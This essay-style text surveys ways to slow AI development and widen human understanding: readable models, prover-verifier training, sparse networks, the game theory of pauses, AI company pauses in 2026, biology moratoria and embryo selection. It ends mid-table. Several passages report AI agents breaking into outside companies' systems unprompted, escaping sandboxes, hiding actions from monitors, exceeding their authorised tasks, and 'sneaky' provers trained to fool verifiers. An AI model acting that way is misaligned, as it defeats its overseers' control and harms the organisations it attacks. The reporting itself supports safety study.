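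Dijkstra predicted that before the end of the 1970s, programmers would need only a few percent of the labour to build the systems that then strained their abilities, and that those systems would have almost no bugs. The blog Wordyard (2006) judged that the first part had essentially come true, because programmers kept producing more ambitious systems, but that the second was "still nowhere in sight". The first judgement is generous, because programmers could have built more ambitious systems without labour falling that far, and faster computers account for some of the progress. Even so, programmers accepted a restriction on how they worked and went on to build larger systems. Dijkstra expected them to use any new ability on problems that had been too hard before, so better methods would not necessarily leave people with machines they fully understood.

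Keep The Future Human would extend mathematical proof to AI. Developers would prove that a system has certain properties, for example that a person can always shut it down. For an autonomous system, they would also have to estimate how likely it is to exceed its limits and justify the estimate, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. Developers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Keep The Future Human expresses hope that AI will help them with longer ones. Neural networks are harder because no programmer writes them line by line. Since nobody can follow Dijkstra's rules when making them, developers have to build legibility into the training.

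### Simple models for tables of data

The American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should train readable models for decisions with serious consequences, instead of training an opaque model and then a second model to explain it, as they often do. An explanation that matches the opaque model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and one that always matched would make the opaque model unnecessary. A model short enough to serve as its own explanation avoids Yampolskiy's trade-off between accurate and comprehensible explanations.

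Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that officials in the American justice system use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, for the best short list of rules and produced this one:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
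2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms.

CORELS puts an explicit price on complexity. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

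(share of cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the loss of accuracy that the user will accept to save one rule. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point. Suppose a list of three rules gets 34% of cases wrong and a list of ten gets 32% wrong. Their scores are 0.37 and 0.42, so CORELS would prefer the shorter list even though it is slightly less accurate. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

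A short list is also easier to use correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of those with three. Readers can see what a short list leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

COMPAS gained very little from more than a hundred extra factors, but the comparison doesn't show that simple rules can match a neural network. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a closer test. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered a readable model that adds up separate contributions from an applicant's features. She reports that readable models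 performed as well as the black boxes, and her team's entry won a prize.

Rudin's explanation is that limited data rarely singles out one best model. Many models with different structures may predict almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. She calls these models a Rashomon set, a name that recalls Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. The team gained more from being able to read the results than from the choice of algorithm, because this let them find and correct mistakes in the data.

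This reasoning works best for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, debt or number of earlier offences. A computer receives a photograph as brightness values for individual pixels, and no short list of rules about pixels will identify a bird. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks perform much better on images and that it is harder to say what would make an image model readable. Her group built a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble typical examples. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from. But they are still neural networks, so although a person can see which two throats the network matched, they can't see how it calculated that the two were alike.

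Language is even harder, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it and people can ask a chatbot about anything. No table with a few meaningful columns could hold the information needed to answer every question. Rudin's evidence therefore supports readable models for many decisions about loans and bail, but it has little bearing on the general-purpose systems that currently cause the most concern.

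For high-stakes decisions, she suggests banning opaque models wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker rule would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Buyers would then know how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by choosing a readable model. Another reason for companies to resist is that it is hard to charge for each use of three rules that anyone can copy.

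### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can leave the inside of a language model opaque and try to make its output easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first tested what happens without this effort. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers then gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid. The contractors made nearly twice as many mistakes on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

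The researchers' alternative was a game between a large model that writes solutions, the prover, and a much smaller model that checks them, the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture that earlier versions of the prover had written. The researchers already knew the correct answers.
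2. The prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly.

The next verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions, so it no longer accepted the same mistakes. As the verifier improved, the helpful prover had to write solutions that a weaker model could reliably recognise as correct.

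Kirchner and colleagues describe the ideal result with two conditions. *Completeness* means the helpful prover always produces correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Real networks satisfy both conditions only approximately.

Although the game did not use human judgements, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they found these solutions as easy to judge as those from the original model, which was much less accurate. However, the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its final accuracy at 60% with the game and 80% without it. Researchers call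 this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax".

The experiment used a single set of fairly easy problems. The method needs known answers for training, so researchers can't apply it directly to unsolved questions. Because the contractors had so little time, their results don't show how many errors a reader with more time would have missed.

The size gap between the two models also mattered. Training followed the same pattern when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover was both weak and hard to read. When the two models were the same size, the prover was accurate but still hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would fix both failures. But if the lower limit is real, the method may stop working for machines that are too far ahead of the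 people checking them.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work. They first trained a solver only to get correct answers, then trained a separate translator to rewrite each solution in a form that a verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answer. In their tests on 1,024 problems with small open-weight models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single model that they trained in roughly the original way was right only 22.3% of the time.

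The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, but Kim and Lee report only that the translations became shorter and more structured. They did not test whether people found them easier to check. They also acknowledge that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. The translator keeps the solver's answers, including the 43% that are wrong, so a reader still has to catch the errors. A translation can help someone verify an answer, but it doesn't record how the solver reached it, so it gives little help in predicting what the solver will do next.

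### Reasoning in ordinary language

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word becomes part of the model's input for the next one, so later steps can use earlier results. The text of a long calculation therefore contains some of the actual working. A reader can spot a wrong number or notice that the model has misunderstood the question without special tools. If a model did all its reasoning in internal numbers, people would have nothing comparable to read.

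Developers may give up some performance by keeping a model's reasoning in words. A model that chooses among 100,000 words and word fragments passes on at most about 17 bits with each choice. If it could instead pass on an internal state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, it would have room for 65,536 bits. Much of that room might be useless, so the difference doesn't measure how much better such a model would be, but it might still tempt developers to let models reason without words.

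People may not be able to follow a model's reasoning even when it is written in words. In the OpenAI experiment, the model wrote its solutions in words, but they became unintelligible because it was rewarded only for its final answer. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped training earlier and accepted a less accurate, more readable model, but they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop.

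Developers could also reward a model for reasoning clearly. Kirchner and colleagues warn that any training pressure on the chain of thought may limit performance and make a model more likely to hide its intentions. They suggest leaving the reasoning alone and having a second model write a separate version for readers, which is close to what Kim and Lee later did. The rewritten version is easier to check than the original reasoning, which may be hard to read, but it is further from what the model did and may leave out how the model really reached its answer.

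Even the original text is an incomplete record, because the model's choice of each word also depends on internal calculations that the reader never sees. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become a less dependable guide in GPT-6 Astra. Developers who want to keep using written reasoning therefore have to measure how dependable it is in each new model, and they may have to reject some training methods even if those methods would raise the model's scores.

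### Networks with most of their connections removed

A more ambitious approach is to make the network simple enough to follow. An ordinary "dense" network uses almost all its weights, and a single unit often helps with many unrelated tasks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained networks at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A unit with so few connections can't easily share its work with many others, so each unit is more likely to end up with a clear job.

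The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model had to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of units and connections, called a *circuit*, that could still do the task when they froze every other unit at its average value. In sparse models, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that were equally good at predicting code.

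The quotation-mark circuit had just 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detected an opening quotation mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and a later part of the network copied the type of mark to the point where the quotation had to close. The model still performed the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit, but did much worse when they disabled only the circuit.

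Another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. It detects whether a list in the code is nested inside another list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. If the brackets give a total signal of 2, the average is 0.2 after ten words but only 0.02 after 100, so the model should fail to detect the nesting when a list is long. In tests, the model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that people can learn something about ordinary networks by studying sparse ones.

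Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of equal ability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading systems. Reading the circuits also takes time, roughly a day for each of three circuits that the researchers chose because they looked simple.

Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to help reduce this drawback. They also found that a larger network with the same number of nonzero weights was more capable and easier to interpret. But they have had difficulty keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even a small model like Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion weights. Complex behaviour would also involve very large circuits. They acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that cannot be described simply.

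A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests whether people can explain single weights as well as whole circuits. It examines OpenAI's sparse coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. This strengthens the evidence that sparse networks are easier to understand, at least when they are small. The finding doesn't reduce the computing power they need, and someone who knew what each weight did might still not understand what millions of them did together.

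Because full-scale sparse models are so expensive, Gao and colleagues also suggest using small ones to study particular behaviours of existing dense models, such as deception. In early experiments, they linked a sparse model to a dense one and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark. This made the dense model much more likely to write the other type.

The extra computation also puts legible networks at a disadvantage under compute caps. If the ratio of sparse to dense training computation stayed the same at larger scales, which nobody has tested, the best sparse model allowed under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would only match a dense model trained with 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP. A uniform cap would therefore favour networks that people can't read. Regulators could allow sparse networks more computation, and inspectors with access to the weights could confirm that a network was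 sparse by counting the zeros.

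## What limits cost and whether they hold under competition

A developer who built only networks that people can understand would fall behind competitors without that restriction. Most capability limits have the same drawback. They also delay any good that stronger machines could do, and they give power to whoever enforces them.

### The cost of waiting

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. If AI added one percentage point to annual growth, a delay of one year would leave later incomes about 1% lower. In a world economy that produces roughly $100 trillion a year, that is a loss of at least $1 trillion a year.

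Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case that delay also leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age-related and other medical causes, and he expects that a superintelligence that did what people wanted would cure disease and reverse ageing. If it ended all deaths on the day of its launch, a six-week delay would lead to about 7 million deaths and a year's delay to about 62 million. New medicine never spreads that fast, so the actual numbers would be lower. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die from surgery but will die of the disease without it.

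His simplest calculation gives the average person another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and so live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the break-even risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

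Besides launching now or never, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die each year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% and a year of research would cut it by a tenth, to 45%. Waiting a year then raises the chance of surviving the launch by five percentage points for everyone still alive. The people who die in the meantime had only an even chance of surviving an immediate launch, so their deaths offset about 1.25 points of that gain, and waiting is clearly better.

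On these assumptions, the best delay would be about nine years if research cut the risk by a tenth each year, and about four years if it halved the risk each year. If research cut the risk by only a hundredth each year, waiting would save too few people to be worth it. Bostrom finds the same pattern, and the best delay is usually under ten years. It is longer if people value the near future more than the distant future or dislike risking their lives. It is shorter if life after the launch would be much better, or if the old, sick and poor get extra weight, since they have the most to gain from an early launch.

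Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system. He suggests that progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and slower after that. Under many of the settings he considers, the best plan is therefore to build AGI quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. This plan assumes that developers can confine a finished system while they study it. OpenAI had trouble confining much weaker systems in 2026.

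### The reply from people who expect catastrophe

Bostrom's opponents can accept his arithmetic and still reject his conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, consider catastrophe almost certain. If the risk is above 97% and research barely lowers it, never launching is the best choice under Bostrom's own formula. People then lose almost nothing by waiting, because the cures would never have reached anyone.

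In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should be more eager for an early launch than the young. Häggström's reaction shows that age matters less than how dangerous a person thinks the launch would be.

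Another objection is that Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today, although extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. He notes that his 2003 work included those generations and reached a very different result, that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complains that the calculation assumes away almost all moral and practical problems, yet people will quote it as a general argument for speed. The reply is that ethics is complicated and it helps to study one part at a time. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but a government would need to consider the other parts before it could set a date.

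The people who choose the launch date may also accept more risk than everyone else would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, while selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should be willing to accept more.

People lose less by delaying AGI if they can get its main benefits another way. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI, since most people alive today could still expect to see it. Narrow tools for medical research, which most proposed limits would allow, could therefore make a long-lasting limit much easier to justify.

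### Who gains when others hold back

A limit that binds only some developers helps the rest. Amodei opposes a complete stop partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He would like "an extra year or two" for safety work, but if American companies slowed by a year and Chinese companies did not, the American companies would lose their lead.

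Politicians in both American parties use this argument. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wants to beat China by innovating faster instead of burdening developers with "European style regulations", and the Democrat Chuck Schumer, who warns that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replies that the main American safety bills require much less than their opponents suggest, such as publishing the rules a company gives its models. This is a good answer for disclosure rules, which take little time to follow, but it applies less to compute caps, which are meant to slow developers down.

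Slower American progress might also slow progress elsewhere, since foreign developers learn from the leading models. *America First* suggests that coordination among American laboratories could therefore hold back foreign open-weight models and preserve the American lead, but calls this speculation.

Limits can also favour large companies over small ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a company with one family of models can afford more easily than the many firms that make small custom models. Amodei's answer is to apply the law only to the companies with the most advanced models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Small firms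 would then be exempt, but a firm that tried to catch up would lose its exemption.

Leading companies may profit from a pause. When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option of slowing down, Manton (2026) remarked in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* that a company with billions of dollars coming in would keep earning while its competitors stood still.

Whoever enforces the limit also gains power. An agency that can block training decides which companies may compete, and a government that forbids others to have powerful systems may be tempted to keep one for itself. Aguirre fears that power would also become concentrated if there were no limits, because a handful of companies could absorb a large share of the economy. The choice is therefore between concentrating power in government and concentrating it in a few companies, and courts and voters can usually hold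 a public agency to account more easily than a private laboratory.

### Why developers race even if they would rather not

Suppose developers A and B can each hold back or race. In the table below, higher numbers mean better outcomes, and A's number comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each developer gets 6 if both hold back and 3 if both race, so both would prefer to hold back together. But if B holds back, A can get 8 instead of 6 by racing. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and only 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

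An enforced penalty can change the outcome. A developer gains 2 points by racing in either column, so an expected penalty above 2 makes holding back the better choice. With a penalty of 5, inspectors would have to catch more than 40% of violations to reach that threshold.

Verification can help even without penalties, because each developer can promise to hold back only as long as the other does. Suppose the numbers are monthly payoffs and the contest will last about ten more months. If A races and B discovers it after two months, A has gained 2 points a month, or 4 points. B then races as well, and A loses 3 points a month for the other eight months, or 24 points. Cheating therefore leaves A worse off, unless two months are enough to win the contest.

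Liability changes the payoffs too. If racing has a 10% chance of causing damage worth 30 points, the expected bill is 3 points:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Holding back is now better for each developer whatever the other does. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If A would go bankrupt after paying 10 points, its expected bill is only 1 point and it would still race. Liability therefore deters accidents that a company could survive more than the catastrophes that most worry supporters of limits. It also does little to deter a foreign competitor the courts can't reach.

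The first table may exaggerate how tempting it is to race. A developer that thought racing could end in disaster for itself might value racing alone at 4 instead of 8. It would then prefer to hold back if it were sure its competitor would too, so it would need reliable information about its competitor more than the threat of a penalty.

Some statements from 2026 fit this version. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors followed similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei's main remedy is to place outside evaluators inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, as some banking supervisors work inside banks. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. But public statements are easy to make, so companies' actions in 2026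 are better evidence of how strongly competition influences them.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their work.

| Company and month | What it stopped | How long |
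|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
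| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety during the August pause. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this type until 28 August. Anthropic announced its own August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, after discovering that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

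OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network and monitoring, and resumed training on 1 October.

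The repairs show that even a short pause can be useful if a company knows what to look for. But OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked the fixes.

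OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). Giving up a product launch is stronger evidence of restraint than pausing to repair software, but it doesn't limit what OpenAI can build or use internally.

Anthropic's November delay is unusual because no incident prompted it. The company wanted more time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* notes that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster, though one day's trading in a company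 that had been public for less than two weeks proves little.

All these pauses were short compared with the year or two that Amodei wants. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of task AI systems can manage doubles every 4.2 months, which means it grows by about 6% in 11 days and 25% in six weeks. METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now postpones about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then.

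### Promises and politics

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The payoff table predicts this for a developer who expects others to race. In November, Anthropic delayed training even though its lead was at most a few months, so it was willing to do more than its written policy required. But a company can easily withdraw a voluntary measure, and Amodei describes the latest measures as experiments.

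La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it to research the next one's capabilities. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days under a law that would bind every leading company. The difference suggests how much competition matters. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic still races towards superintelligence so that it can set an example as a leader, and that this encourages other companies to race too.

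The wider campaign for a slower pace is named after *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of AI companies. Amodei linked to it on 12 September in his first essay, which called for embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

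President Trump did not, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported, and promising never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so in the payoff table it may provide some information about competitors but no penalty. The United States and China also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but not on a limit.

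Companies that agree to slow down also face competition law, which normally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a lawsuit, begun within ten days of Amodei's essay, which claims that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers. A legal exemption would remove the problem, but Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one "a ruse". A government could also avoid the problem by imposing the limit itself.

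By 30 November, 11 weeks after the first essay, the United States had passed no new law on the subject. That day, Amodei proposed that an agency should be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to compute caps but suggests no figures. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety measures improved and human abilities grew. Under such a rule, developers would be allowed to build stronger machines as enhancement made people more capable, so the understanding gap might never close.

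OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute and use it to compare models on the same text. But reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, and no particular perplexity corresponds to human intelligence. OpenAI would therefore also use other tests, and would require developers to show that they could still monitor a model before passing the first threshold.

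### Two earlier moratoria

Biologists have twice tried to hold back a powerful technique. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might escape from a laboratory. Researchers widely observed the moratorium until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as evidence grew that most of the work was safe.

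Conditions favored restraint. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the request covered a clearly defined list, and waiting several months did scientists little harm. Many American researchers also depended on NIH grants, so the agency could punish violations by withdrawing money. The guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, but the biotechnology industry had barely begun. AI companies in 2026 have far more money at stake and no common funder that could discipline them.

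The limit on editing the genes of human embryos was less successful. At a summit in December 2015, scientists from several countries declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies until the method was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. He had worked largely in secret, and Chinese investigators said he had forged the ethical approval. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

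He Jiankui's experiment needed only a small team and ordinary fertility equipment, so other scientists had little chance of noticing it in time. His violation did not start a race, however. Most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead of edited, and clinics that held back lost few patients to him. In the payoff table, they would have gained almost nothing by racing. Large AI training runs are harder to hide than an embryo-editing experiment because they need thousands of scarce chips. But an AI developer who gets ahead can take customers from every competitor.

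## Raising human intelligence through genetics and drugs

If limits on machines hold for only a few years, people could use those years to become more capable. Drugs work within hours but have small effects, while genetic methods that might have large effects would take at least a generation.

Researchers usually measure general mental ability by IQ. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Twin studies attribute at least half of the variation among adults to genetic differences. Thousands of common genetic variants contribute, each shifting the average score by a small fraction of a point.

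### How to build a polygenic score

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers build one in five steps:

1. They collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people.
2. At each of several million places where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter, they count whether a person has zero, one or two copies of a given letter. They then estimate how much the average test result changes with each extra copy. This is a genome-wide association study.
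3. They shrink the estimates, because many reflect chance, and adjust for neighbouring letters that people tend to inherit together.
4. For a new person, they multiply each effect by the number of copies and add up the results.
5. They test the score on people whose data they did not use to build it.

Suppose three variants have effects of +0.03, −0.02 and +0.01 IQ points per copy. Someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third has a score of 0.06 − 0.02 = +0.04 points. The score sold by Nucleus Genomics, an American company, combines about seven million variants, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

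Researchers describe a score's accuracy by the share of a trait's variance it explains. A score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ correlates with IQ at √0.12, or about 0.35. People who are one SD above average on the score are about 0.35 × 15 = 5 IQ points above average.

The quality of the intelligence test also affects how much a genetic score appears to explain. Many studies use UK Biobank, a British health study whose reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. When people retake the test, their two results correlate at only about 0.61, which means that much of the variation is noise, and no genetic score could predict it. A genetic score that explains 12% of the variance in test results therefore explains about 20% (12/0.61) of the variance in the underlying ability. This correction is reasonable, since genes don't affect a person's luck on the day, but corrected and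 uncorrected figures are hard to compare.

### Why siblings are harder to predict

Siblings get their DNA from the same two parents, so the genetic variance between them is only about half that in the whole population. This leaves less variation for a genetic score to measure when comparing them.

A score also picks up some effects that don't come from the person's own genes. If a variant that has no effect on intelligence is common in a prosperous region with good schools, researchers may mistake the effect of the schools for an effect of the variant. Similarly, a variant that makes parents read more might help their child even if the child doesn't inherit it. Siblings usually share a region and a home, so comparing them removes most of these effects.

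How much accuracy a score keeps when siblings are compared depends on the trait. According to UC Davis, a score that predicts years of education explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but about 5% among siblings. Scores for intelligence seem to lose less. Herasight, another American screening company, tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank. The score explained about 16% of the variance in test results in the ordinary comparison, and its effects within families corresponded to about 13%. Herasight kept some details of the method secret, so outsiders can't rebuild the score.

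### What choosing among embryos can achieve

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and doctors usually transfer one at a time. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculate its score. Compared with choosing at random, the expected gain in IQ points from transferring the highest-scoring embryo is

*i* × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

*R*² is the share of variance that the score explains, halved because siblings differ less than strangers. The factor *i* is how many SDs the best of the group usually stands above its average, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. With ten embryos and a score that explains 12%, the gain is

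1.54 × 15 × √(0.12/2) ≈ 5.7 points

Most couples would gain less. Choosing among five embryos gives 4.3 points, and many couples have fewer than five healthy ones. Transfers can also fail, and if each has an even chance of leading to a birth, parents will often need their second or third choice, which lowers the gain from ten embryos to about 4.1 points. Scores are less accurate for people unlike those in the original study, most of whom had European ancestors. In a test on American children, the effect of Herasight's score was about a third smaller for African Americans, which would cut the gain from 5.7 points to 3.8.

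Published estimates of the gain from embryo selection differ mainly because they assume polygenic scores of different quality. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated the maximum gain if all additive genetic effects were known. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues used the much weaker scores then available. They also tested the method on height in large families with adult children, and the child with the highest score was the tallest in only about a quarter of the families. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's assessment, considers both a published score and the best score that common variants would allow. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports the figures for Vitruvian, the set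 of scores that Nucleus launched in September 2026.

| Estimate | Variance explained | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | Scores available in 2019 | About 3 points |
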